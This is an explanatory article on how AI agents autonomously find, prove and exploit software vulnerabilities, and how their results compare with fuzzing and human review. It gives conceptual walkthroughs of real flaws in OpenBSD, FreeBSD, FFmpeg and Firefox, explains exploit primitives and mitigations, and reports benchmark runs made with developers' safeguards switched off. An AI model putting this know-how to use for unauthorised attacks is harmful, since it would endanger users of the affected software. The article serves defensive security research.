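# How AI models find, exploit and fix software vulnerabilities on their own, and how they compare with human security researchers

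## Vulnerabilities, exploits and what "autonomous" means

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the program's security rules forbid, such as reading another person's messages, logging in without a password or taking over the whole machine. Security researchers look for these flaws so that the software's maintainers can fix them, while attackers look for them to use them. Both groups have long had specialised tools, but people mostly decided where to look and what to try. Since early 2026, general-purpose language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made many of those decisions.

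The AI company Anthropic announced one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that it could find previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and every major web browser, and write attacks that use them. Anthropic had not deliberately trained the model to do this, and the team attributes the ability to general gains in coding, reasoning and working unaided.

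Such claims are easy to misread because "found a vulnerability" can mean anything from flagging a suspicious line of code to breaking into a system, and people use "autonomous" for at least three different arrangements between a model and its users.

### Two kinds of flaw

A running program keeps its data in memory, which is like a long row of numbered boxes. Some programming languages, especially C and C++, let programmers work with the box numbers directly. A mistake with those numbers, called a memory-safety flaw, can make the program use boxes it should not touch, such as those past the end of the space it reserved or in space it has already given back. Operating systems, browsers and basic system tools are written largely in C and C++, so these flaws turn up in the software that matters most. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of them, though programmers can turn off the protection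 where code has to deal directly with hardware.

In a logic flaw, every memory access is valid, but the program still does something its rules forbid. Suppose a pharmacy's photo-printing kiosk reserves room for a 100-character caption but never checks the caption's length. A longer caption spills into neighbouring memory, which is a memory-safety flaw. The kiosk also has a logic flaw if it reprints old orders for anyone who enters an order number, without checking whose order it is. A stranger could then print another customer's photos without causing a memory error or a crash.

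A tool can detect a program accessing the wrong memory, but only someone who knows what the kiosk is meant to do can see anything wrong with the reprint. Carlini and colleagues say they concentrated on memory-safety flaws partly because an automatic check could confirm nearly every one, while they had no equally good check for logic flaws. Published research on AI and vulnerabilities therefore tends to be firmest on memory safety, and claims about logic flaws rely more on human judgement.

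### A crash is a long way from control

Suppose a customer brings the kiosk a picture with an overlong caption. The program most probably crashes on the garbled data, and the pharmacist restarts it. An input like this picture, which shows that a flaw is real, is called a proof of concept. The customer has not yet gained anything by crashing the kiosk, though other people have had to wait.

Making the kiosk run the customer's own instructions (arbitrary code execution) is much harder. The spilled characters must overwrite data that controls what the program does next, and the new value must send the program somewhere useful to the customer. The kiosk randomizes its memory addresses each time it starts, so the customer does not know what value to use and may need a second flaw that leaks an address. Even then, the photo program may run inside a sandbox, a barrier that confines it, in which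 case the customer controls the pictures and the printer but needs yet another flaw to reach the payment system.

The random addresses are an example of a mitigation, a defence that makes a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. An exploit is the finished input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain something forbidden. Security researchers call each reusable ability gained while building one, such as reading or writing a chosen piece of memory, an exploit primitive. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) makes this distinction when it reports that the model found flaws and primitives in two browsers but did not produce a complete exploit on its own in those tests.

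Real flaws fall all along this range. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that crashes the program. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to build a working exploit from it. Another flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, lets a remote attacker crash a machine at will. That doesn't give the attacker control either, but repeated crashes could keep a company's network down. A third, in the operating system FreeBSD, gave a stranger on the internet complete control of any server running a common file-sharing service.

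### From finding to fixing

Work on a vulnerability has several stages, and skill at one does not guarantee skill at the next. Finding a flaw means suspecting that some piece of code is wrong. Proving it requires an input that triggers the fault. An attacker then exploits the flaw. Defenders often skip that stage, but sometimes they attempt it because it is a good way to learn how serious a flaw is. With the FreeBSD flaw, Anthropic's team might have assumed from the source code that a standard mitigation would block any attack. They learned that the mitigation did not cover that part of the program only by trying to exploit the flaw.

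Reporting a flaw means describing it privately to the maintainers and giving them time to act before publishing it. Anthropic allows 90 days, with a possible extension of 45. A flaw is a zero-day while the maintainers don't know about it and so have no fix. Once they have disclosed or fixed it, it becomes an N-day, which remains on every machine that hasn't been updated. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users. It is dangerous because anyone who reads the fix carefully can see where the flaw was.

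People have several established ways of finding vulnerabilities. In code review, a researcher reads the program and looks for assumptions that an attacker could break. This is slow, but a reviewer who understands the program's purpose can catch logic flaws as well as memory errors. Fuzzing requires almost no understanding of the program. A tool feeds it a very large number of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for open-source projects. Fuzzers have found many memory-safety flaws, but they are poor at finding logic flaws because, as in the kiosk example, no crash reveals the fault.

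Fuzzing works best with a sanitizer, a tool that developers build into a test version of a program to report illegal memory use as it happens. Sanitizers are reliable at detecting faults but less reliable at showing how serious they are. In November 2024 a fuzzer found a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The sanitizer classed it as an illegal read because it flagged only the first bad access. Carlini and colleagues point out that the kernel then used the same faulty position to write to memory, which is far more useful to an attacker than a read.

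Penetration testing targets an organisation rather than a single program. The organisation hires testers to attack its systems within agreed limits and report how far they got. The testers are as likely to get in through a weak password or a careless setting as through a flaw in code. In a bug bounty, a company publishes rules about what outsiders may test and pays for valid reports. Someone at the company has to read every report to determine which ones are valid.

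### Agents and scaffolds

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when software lets it repeatedly run commands, read the results and decide on the next step until it finishes or runs out of time. This software, called the scaffold or harness, supplies the tools, splits up the work and collects the results.

Anthropic's team used a fairly simple scaffold for Mythos Preview. They placed the program and its source code in an isolated container with no internet connection and prompted the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The agent read code, formed a guess, ran the program to test it, and ended with either a bug report or a statement that it had found nothing. The team ran many copies of the agent and, to keep them from all finding the same flaw, gave each a different file to focus on, starting with the files the model had ranked as most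 promising. A final agent then read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and important.

A scaffold, or a test built around one, may also include an oracle, an automatic check of whether a claimed crash, primitive or exploit is real. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a set of 898 exploitation tasks built from real vulnerabilities, hides a secret value that an agent can read only by running code with privileges it should not have. An agent that submits the right value has broken in, but it may have used an easier flaw than the intended one, so a second AI agent reads the whole attempt to check which flaw it used.

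Wang and colleagues tested models paired with scaffolds, such as GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex CLI, or a Chinese model with Anthropic's Claude Code. Each score applies to a particular pairing, time limit (two hours in their main comparison) and set of safeguards. The main ExploitGym runs took place under special access programmes with the developers' safeguards switched off, so they measure the models' capabilities, which may be much greater than what an ordinary subscriber could get out of them.

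### Three meanings of "autonomous"

Strictly, an agent works autonomously when nobody helps it after the first instruction. How much that proves depends on what the instruction contained.

An agent may be given only a target. For FreeBSD, Anthropic's team gave its agents the source code and asked them to find a vulnerability. It also asked them to write exploits so that the team could report the most severe flaws. After several hours and hundreds of files, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit with no human involvement after the request. People had chosen FreeBSD and built the scaffold, but they had not told the model where to look or whether there was a vulnerability to find. Anthropic engineers without formal security training have made similar requests in the evening and had a working exploit the next morning.

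In other tests, the agent is given a known flaw or its fix. In an experiment on the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview received a list of 100 publicly known memory flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked out 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user administrator access to the machine. Carlini and colleagues describe the resulting exploits as completely autonomous, and by the strict definition they are, but the agent did not have to find the flaws itself. ExploitGym goes further by giving the agent an input that triggers the flaw and a written description of it, though it withholds the fix by default. Starting from a known flaw is realistic, because any attacker who studies a published fix is in much the same position.

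A model's training data may have included a publicly known flaw, perhaps along with somebody else's exploit for it, a doubt that does not arise with zero-days. Carlini and colleagues grant that this is conceivable for their Linux exploits but do not believe it happened, because the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for zero-days, which it cannot have memorised. That is a reasonable argument, but outsiders could not test it in April 2026 because most of these zero-day exploits were still secret. The team had published only cryptographic fingerprints of some of them, so that it could later prove it had them at the time.

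In other cases a human steers at key moments. An independent security company got the older Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit the same FreeBSD flaw, but only with human guidance. Human help can also begin partway through a project. In its work on browsers, Mythos Preview found and combined the primitives it needed unaided, but researchers then worked with it to make the result more damaging, so it would be misleading to call the whole project autonomous.

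AI companies do not always use the strict definition. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rates its models on a scale of dangerous capabilities. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the "Critical" level in cybersecurity as the ability to find unknown flaws and devise new attacks on a wide range of well-defended software "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed a hint every few hours could still fit that description.

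### The models

Seven models recur in the evidence from 2026, and some were more widely available to the public than others. Claude Opus 4.6 was an ordinary commercial product. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases New Model That’s Adept at Financial Research* (2026) covered its launch, and TechInformed reported that it cost the same as earlier Opus models. Mythos Preview went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing critical software before models of similar ability become widely available. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale that same month (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026; The Decoder, 2026). At the US government's request, it was more cautious with the initial release of GPT-5.6 Sol, and a wider release followed about two weeks later (Polinder, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna*, 2026).

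GLM-5.3 is a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to SemiAnalysis, it has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from further training. Z.ai delayed publishing the model's weights, the files that let other people run it on their own computers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the delay to cybersecurity risk.

When GPT-6 Astra launched, its most powerful cybersecurity abilities were to be limited to a small group of trusted testers (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), although by the following week OpenAI was offering the model itself to businesses in general (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Astra*). OpenAI scrapped the planned GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came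 with tighter limits on cybersecurity help, which OpenAI says may hamper some legitimate vulnerability research (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates*, 2026).

| Model | Developer | First released or announced (2026) | Who could use it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 5 February | The public | Bloomberg Government; TechInformed |
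| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April | Selected companies and open-source developers | Carlini and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 23 April | Paying ChatGPT and Codex users; software developers from 24 April | OpenAI; The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 26 June | Selected partners; the public from 9 July | OpenAI; Polinder |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 14 August | Weights delayed | SemiAnalysis; *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* |
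| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September | Selected organisations; paying customers within about a week | Axios; OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November | Paying customers, universities and software developers | Rojas |

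## How models search code for unknown vulnerabilities

An operating system has many thousands of source files, and most of them contain nothing an attacker could use. Anyone searching for vulnerabilities has to decide which code to examine and then find the flaws in it. Anthropic left nearly all of both tasks to its model Mythos Preview.

### From request to bug report

Each search runs in an isolated container, so the code the agent runs cannot affect other systems, and the agent cannot look up other people's bug reports.

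Before starting the agents, Carlini and colleagues ask the model to rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A 1 means the file cannot contain a vulnerability, perhaps because it only defines some constants. A 5 might go to a file that reads raw data from the internet or checks who a user is, since an attacker's input reaches that code first. The team starts with the files rated 5 and works down the list.

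Each agent then works through its own file in a loop. For example, it might read a function and suspect that nothing limits the length of an incoming message. It runs the program and sends a message that should break it. If nothing happens, either the suspicion was wrong or the message never reached the suspect code. To find out which, the agent can add lines that print what the program is doing, or use a debugger to pause the program and look at its memory. It repeats this process until it has a proof of concept or gives up.

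Giving each agent a different file keeps copies of the same model from all searching the same suspicious places. It also extends the search to code that people skip. The FreeBSD flaw that let strangers take control of a server had been there for 17 years. Carlini and colleagues suggest that reviewers skip such files because they assume somebody has already checked them.

### Two harmless-looking mistakes in OpenBSD

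The oldest flaw Mythos Preview had found by April was 27 years old. It was in the way OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, keeps track of data it has sent over a network. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed it.

Computers send data in numbered pieces, and the receiver acknowledges what arrives. At first a receiver could only acknowledge everything up to a certain point, so when one piece went missing, the sender had to repeat all the later ones too. A 1996 proposal let the receiver list the separate ranges it had, and OpenBSD adopted this in 1998. The sender keeps a list of the gaps. If it has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the receiver has confirmed 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, the list has one gap, from 11 to 14. For each new acknowledgement, OpenBSD goes through the list and shrinks or deletes the gaps that the newly confirmed data fills. If the acknowledgement shows that later data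 is missing, OpenBSD adds a new gap at the end.

The programmers checked that an acknowledged range ended within the data currently in transit, but they forgot to check where it started. This is normally harmless, because a receiver that claims to have bytes −5 to 10 gets the same treatment as one that claims 1 to 10.

The code for adding a gap contains another mistake. If a single acknowledgement deletes the only gap on the list and also calls for a new one, the code has nothing to attach the new gap to, so it writes to an invalid address and the machine crashes. This looked impossible. To delete the gap, the acknowledged range has to start at or before the gap's first byte, but to add a new one, it has to start after the highest byte acknowledged so far, which is further along.

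This was possible because of how computers compare byte numbers, which run up to a maximum and then start again from zero, like the hours on a clock. To decide which of two numbers came first, OpenBSD subtracted one from the other and checked whether the result was negative. This measures the shorter way round the clock, so 11 o'clock comes before 1 o'clock. The method works while the two numbers are less than half the clock apart, as they always are in genuine traffic. But OpenBSD didn't check the start of the range, so an attacker could put it much further away. Both comparisons then gave the result the attacker needed, and the code deleted its only gap and tried to add another.

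Reviewers could easily have missed this flaw. One who noticed only the missing check could correctly conclude that it was harmless by itself, and one who noticed only the problem with the empty list could show that no acknowledgement would trigger it. To find the flaw, they had to consider both mistakes together with a weakness in the comparison that legitimate traffic never exposes.

### What reading finds that fuzzing misses

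FFmpeg, the video library, is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world, but fuzzers had missed a flaw in it for 16 years. The H.264 video format divides each frame into one or more slices, each a run of small square blocks. When FFmpeg smooths the edge of a block, it sometimes needs pixels from the neighbouring block, but only if both blocks belong to the same slice. It checks this in a table that gives the slice number for every position in the frame. One special number marks positions that belong to no slice.

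The special number is the largest that fits in the table, but the counter that numbers the slices can go higher. In a frame with enough slices, one slice gets the special number. When FFmpeg smooths a block of that slice at the edge of the picture, it looks up the empty position beyond the edge, finds a matching number and treats a block that doesn't exist as a neighbour. It then writes outside its memory. The special number dates from 2003 and was harmless until a programmer reorganised the code in 2010.

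Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so a fuzzer that garbles them will almost never produce a frame with enough slices to trigger the fault. Many fuzzers also keep and build on inputs that run new lines of code, but this doesn't help here because a frame with five slices and a frame with far too many run much the same lines until the fault occurs. Someone reading the code can notice that the counter can exceed what the table can hold without making a video.

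In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues described a similar case in CGIF, a library for handling GIF images. CGIF's author had assumed that compressed data is always smaller than the original. Claude Opus 4.6 knew enough about the compression method to see when this would be false, and it built an image that showed this. The team notes that tests could run every line and take every branch of CGIF without revealing the flaw.

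Opus 4.6 sometimes tried another method before reading the code. With GhostScript, which processes PDF files, it tried fuzzing and then ordinary code review, but neither revealed a flaw. It then read the project's change history, found an old security fix, and found another place in the code that needed the same fix. With OpenSC, a tool for smart cards, it searched for a function that C programmers often misuse after two other approaches had failed. It found a flaw in a line that fuzzers had seldom reached because so many conditions had to hold first.

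For these searches, the team gave the model a simulated computer with standard tools, including fuzzers and debuggers, but no instructions for using them and no special scaffold. By the time Opus 4.6 went on sale, the team had used this setup to find more than 500 human-confirmed, high-severity flaws in open-source software. All were memory-safety flaws, the kind the team was looking for, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the model finds other kinds.

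### What a search costs

Anthropic ran its scaffold on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, or under $20 a run. The run that found the networking flaw cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. A team looking for a flaw like this one therefore has to pay for the other runs too. The search also turned up several dozen lesser findings, so the average cost per finding was a few hundred dollars, not counting the cost of checking them. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000.

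Suppose each run has the same chance, p, of finding a certain flaw. The chance that one run misses it is 1 − p, and the chance that n runs all miss it is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. So:

chance of at least one find in n runs = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a single run has a one in a thousand chance of finding the flaw, a thousand runs have a 63% chance of finding it at least once. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 runs, which would cost up to $60,000 at the price of the OpenBSD search. One success in a thousand runs also gives only a rough estimate of the chance per run, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. A second search of the same size might find nothing, or find the flaw several times.

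The formula assumes that every run has the same chance of finding a given flaw and that the runs are independent. Anthropic's procedure deliberately breaks the first assumption, because an agent assigned to the wrong file has almost no chance of finding a particular flaw. The second assumption is more worrying, because all the agents share one model's blind spots, and no number of runs will find a flaw that the model cannot recognise. If half the flaws in a program have a 1% chance of discovery per run and the other half have none, the average chance is 0.5%. Using that average, the formula predicts that a thousand runs will find 99% of the flaws, when they will actually find about half.

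### Searches by other teams

The security company AISLE (2026) used AI to find all twelve vulnerabilities fixed in the 27 January 2026 release of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts a large share of the world's internet traffic. OpenSSL's chief technology officer, Tomáš Mráz, confirmed that AISLE had reported all twelve. One was of high severity, one moderate and ten low, according to AISLE. OpenSSL used the company's fixes for five of them. AISLE also reported six other problems that OpenSSL fixed before the faulty code was released.

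Three of the twelve flaws that AI found in OpenSSL dated from 1998 to 2000, and one was older than OpenSSL, which inherited it from the library it grew out of. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes AISLE's statement that other teams, including Google's, had fuzzed the code for millions of processor-hours and audited it for more than two decades.

AISLE calls its analyser autonomous, but it also thanks four of its researchers for their part in the discoveries and does not say which decisions they made. This makes its result hard to compare with Anthropic's, where people did nothing between the request and the report. The result also can't be credited to a single model, because AISLE combines commercial models with open ones that it has trained further on its own expertise, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered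 hacks* (2026).

AISLE and Anthropic have begun to search the same code. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, the project's official list, credits a flaw published in April jointly to two AISLE researchers and one from Anthropic. Anthropic also described its search of FFmpeg in April, and in August AISLE announced six serious flaws in that code, one of them 19 years old.

Google started earlier, in 2024, when its security researchers at Project Zero and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, built an agent called Big Sleep. Google Project Zero (2024) reported the agent's first real discovery, a memory-safety flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached a release. Willison (2024) explains that Big Sleep, which then ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, was suited to looking for variants of flaws that developers had already fixed elsewhere, a narrower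 task than open-ended search. Google's researchers tried to find the SQLite flaw again by fuzzing and failed. ITPro reported that they still called their results "highly experimental" and thought a fuzzer built for the specific target would do at least as well.

In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had helped find another SQLite flaw, which only attackers knew about and were about to use. Google Cloud credits the find partly to the company's intelligence on attackers, so the agent had some guidance in its search. A month later, Dataconomy (2025) reported Big Sleep's first batch of 20 flaws in open-source software, including FFmpeg.

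By 2026, Big Sleep and CodeMender, an agent that repairs code, were checking all new changes to the Chrome browser every 24 hours, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). In May they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users, including a critical one. A separate Gemini scaffold searches the existing code. Google gives it Chrome's entire history of changes and past vulnerabilities, and runs models over the same code repeatedly because they may find a flaw on one pass that they missed on another. The scaffold found a 13-year-old flaw. An attacker who had taken over the part of Chrome that displays web pages could have used it to escape the sandbox and read files on the computer.

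Chrome versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. SecurityWeek attributes the increase to Google's Gemini scaffold. Reports from outsiders probably contributed too, since by March Google had received more bug reports than in all of 2025. Google still relies on fuzzing, particularly for bugs that involve distant parts of the browser or an unlikely combination of operations.

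### Logic flaws and programs without source code

A model is more likely than a fuzzer to find a logic flaw, because it can often tell from the code what a function is for. Mythos Preview can recognise that a login function should admit only authorised users, and look for a way round the check even when every line runs without error.

Carlini and colleagues say the model found many such flaws. In web applications, some let strangers make themselves administrators, and others let them log in without a password or the second code that many sites require. In widely used encryption libraries, the model found mistakes that would let an attacker read encrypted messages or forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. It also found that the Linux kernel, by design, gives ordinary programs one of its own memory addresses, which undermines the randomisation of those addresses.

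One of the encryption flaws became public on the day of the announcement. Developers had fixed almost none of the others, so outsiders had little to examine. The team also had no automatic check for logic flaws. Its claim that the model finds them "reliably" is therefore much less well supported than the memory-safety results.

Closed-source programs require another step because companies usually sell them as machine code, without the source code or the names that would help a person follow it. Anthropic's team first had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from the machine code. They then gave the model both versions and asked it to search the reconstruction for vulnerabilities and check any it found against the original. The check matters because an error in the reconstruction can look like a flaw in the real program.

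The rest of the procedure was the same as for open-source software. The team worked offline and followed the rules of each company's bug bounty. They report attacks that could shut down servers remotely, flaws that gave them full control of smartphones, and ways for an ordinary user to take over a desktop operating system. None of these flaws had a fix in April, and Anthropic had published only fingerprints of two of the reports. If the results hold up, keeping source code secret protects a program less than it used to.

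### How much depends on the model

Within two days of Anthropic's announcement, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, argued that finding these flaws did not require a model like Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he gave eight small or cheap models the one FreeBSD function that contained the famous flaw, along with some context, such as that its input came from the network. All eight found the flaw in a single reply, without tools. The smallest model cost 11 cents per million tokens, the word fragments that companies charge by.

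The same models had mixed results on the OpenBSD flaw. GPT-OSS-120b, a model that anyone can download, identified the whole chain of mistakes and suggested essentially the same fix that OpenBSD had adopted. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, classified the OpenBSD code as secure. On a short exercise with code that looks vulnerable but isn't, some small models did better than much larger ones. Fort concludes that no model is best at security work in general, and that success depends mostly on the system that chooses the code and checks the answers, which is the kind of system AISLE sells.

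Fort had said that the tests did not cover searching a whole program, and that a good scaffold would narrow down the code to examine. The obvious objection is that Fort had already done that searching for the models. In an online discussion, *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one commenter contrasted finding a needle in a haystack with telling a needle from a single straw.

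False alarms are a more serious difficulty. Fort gave six of the models both the flawed function and the repaired one, three times each. They reported the flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed version, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version. At that rate, a model checking a file with 100 functions, one of them flawed, would flag the flawed function and about 66 good ones. Ordinary code may cause fewer false alarms than a function that closely resembles a flawed one, but the FreeBSD kernel has about 35,000 files, so even a much lower rate would produce far more false alarms than real flaws.

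Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how well models find flaws when they have to do more of the searching. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and ran each model eight times per flaw. The models named the right function as their main finding in one of 40 runs for OpenBSD and two of 40 for FreeBSD. They did far better when given only the function. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time. On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 usually saw the missing check and the crash, but nearly always missed the wraparound arithmetic that connected them. Gemini missed the flaw in all eight runs.

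Eight runs are not many, though. By the formula above, a model with a 10% chance of finding a flaw per run would miss it all eight times in 43% of such tests. Anthropic needed about a thousand runs across OpenBSD to find the flaw once, but that total doesn't show how often Mythos Preview succeeds when it starts in the right file. Results also depend on the set-up. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs, but The Decoder reports that it found the flaw in all three runs when the security firm Vidoc tried to reproduce the discovery. GPT-5.4 failed every time in Vidoc's test.

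In 2025 the security company Forescout tested 50 models, and 55% of them failed at basic vulnerability research. In 2026 it repeated the work with eight newer models running as agents, and all eight solved both of its short exercises. Forescout then gave them a real program, an old version of OpenNDS, which runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. It asked them to find critical flaws that would let an attacker run code. Forescout had already found some by hand, and it removed several of the easier ones. Only three of the eight models found a real flaw, in five of 40 runs. In 28 runs the models reported flaws that didn't exist or that nobody could exploit. Opus 4.6 had three of the five successful runs, and it found one flaw that Forescout's researchers had missed.

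Forescout also tried a more elaborate scaffold called RAPTOR, in which Claude agents sort through warnings from conventional code-scanning tools. RAPTOR first rejected 66 of 72 warnings about the latest version of OpenNDS. Another agent, which could test a running copy of the program, rejected four more. The remaining two were real, previously unknown vulnerabilities. But RAPTOR missed the flaw that Opus 4.6 had found with a simple request, because the scanning tools could not follow data from one programming language into another and so never flagged it for the agents to review.

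The best way to isolate the model's contribution is to change only the model. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs and grades the worst crash a model causes from each. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest grades and Mythos Preview caused 595, so the choice of model clearly matters, at least for finding ways to crash programs.

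Fort ran a second experiment to answer the charge of having done the searching for the models. *System Over Model* describes a deliberately crude scanner that goes through every file in a program. A cheap model writes a short briefing on each file, uses it to look for flaws, and then rechecks its findings over several rounds. It can search the rest of the code for a word or phrase but cannot run any code. In tests on the file with the known FreeBSD flaw, six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in one of 18 runs after the repair. GPT-OSS-20b, which had raised a false alarm every time in the earlier test, raised none. The two tests did not use identical sets of models, but the improvement suggests that even a simple scaffold can correct much of a weak model's overconfidence.

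Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, 7.5 million lines of code, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. The scanner found new bugs, and the FreeBSD maintainer responsible for the affected code confirmed one and began fixing it. FreeBSD's security team began investigating another, which was about 26 years old. All of Fort's experiments that weekend, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100.

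This disproves the strong claim that only a restricted model can find old flaws in a well-tested operating system, but it does not show that cheap models match Mythos Preview. Fort tested the scanner on the FreeBSD flaw, where a message is too long for the space set aside for it, but reported no test on the OpenBSD flaw, which takes much more reasoning to find. Fort also expects the scanner to miss many of the OpenSSL flaws and most complicated logic errors. Anthropic's claims also covered building exploits, an area where Epoch AI, a research organisation, judges that Mythos Preview was a major advance.

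The low price also doesn't include the human work of checking the results. After the scanner rechecked its own findings, hundreds remained for FreeBSD alone, and many were wrong. With help from AI coding assistants, Fort manually reviewed the 30 to 40 findings the scanner rated highest.

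## How reports are checked, and how many prove real

A model can write a convincing report in minutes, but a maintainer may need hours or days to show that it is wrong. Mozilla says in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that this imbalance made most AI-written reports unwelcome until a few months before the article. Automated search therefore helps only if people can identify and discard its mistakes quickly.

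### What a sanitizer can settle

For memory-safety flaws, a sanitizer does most of the checking. It detects illegal memory accesses, so its result doesn't depend on how persuasive the agent's explanation is. Carlini and colleagues say that the sanitizer they used, AddressSanitizer, separates real bugs from imaginary ones perfectly, and they report no false alarms in FFmpeg.

The sanitizer also helps during the search, because the agent finds out at once whether a guess was right and can try again if it was wrong. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues found in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (2026) that Claude works best when it can check its own work with a tool like this.

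A sanitizer error proves only that the program misused its memory in that test, not that an attacker could deliver the same input in real life. If the photo kiosk accepts overlong captions only through a service menu behind a locked panel, the sanitizer will report the same error as it would if any customer could type one in.

A sanitizer can't confirm reports of logic flaws, such as the kiosk reprinting strangers' photos. A person or another model has to judge those reports, and either can misunderstand what the program is for.

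### From the first agent to the maintainer

Anthropic's searching agent must include a proof of concept and steps to reproduce the bug in each report. A second agent reviews the reports and removes false alarms, along with real bugs that would affect perhaps one user in a million, in obscure circumstances.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms that pass the first. Suppose 1,000 reports include 100 real flaws, and a checker accepts 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. That leaves 90 real flaws and 90 false alarms. A second checker with the same accuracy would reduce these to 81 real flaws and 9 false alarms. But this assumes the two checkers make unrelated mistakes. If both are copies of one model and misread the code in the same way, the second will accept many of the first one's false alarms. Running the program to test each reported flaw avoids this problem.

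People check the findings next. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company or one of six outside security firms reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a report for the maintainers. The maintainers then decide for themselves whether it is a vulnerability.

Human reviewers have not kept up with the models. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them (17%) and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. Maintainers had received 5,087 findings, more than half of them directly, without this independent review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked reports.

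### Firefox

Firefox provides some of the best evidence because its own developers judged the findings. Early in 2026, Anthropic's team asked Claude Opus 4.6 to search the browser, starting with the part that runs JavaScript, the language used to make web pages interactive. Within twenty minutes, the model reported that Firefox could keep using memory it had already given back. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed the flaw, and the team sent it to Mozilla with a suggested fix. By then, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla encouraged the team to send all its findings in bulk without checking each one, even if some of the crashes turned out to be unrelated to security.

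Opus 4.6 searched nearly 6,000 files, and the team sent Mozilla 112 reports. Carlini and colleagues later wrote that Mozilla had confirmed every one as a real bug. Most of the bugs were not vulnerabilities, however. According to Ben Asher and colleagues, the work led to 22 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and Mozilla rated 14 of those as high severity. That is about one CVE entry for every five reports. The 14 high-severity flaws were equal to almost a fifth of all those Mozilla fixed in Firefox in 2025.

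Mozilla's team said it trusted the reports because they came with small test cases, detailed proofs of concept and suggested fixes. It had tried older models such as GPT-4 for reviewing code without running it, but they raised too many false alarms to be practical. After receiving Anthropic's findings, Mozilla built its own scaffold on top of its fuzzing system so agents could write and run test cases. It refined the scaffold with Opus 4.6 and then switched to Mythos Preview.

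Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla treated all of them as security bugs and rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger a high-severity bug. A moderate bug would be rated high if it didn't require the victim to do something unusual and complicated. Low-severity bugs, such as a crash that an attacker can't exploit further, are annoying but do little harm.

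If AddressSanitizer reports certain kinds of memory error, Mozilla assumes that an attacker could exploit the bug with enough effort. It doesn't usually build an exploit to check. This approach reduces the risk of dismissing a dangerous bug and leaves more time for fixing others. The tool that confirms a bug therefore also largely determines its severity rating, so an agent that keeps working until AddressSanitizer reports an error will produce many bugs that Mozilla rates as high severity.

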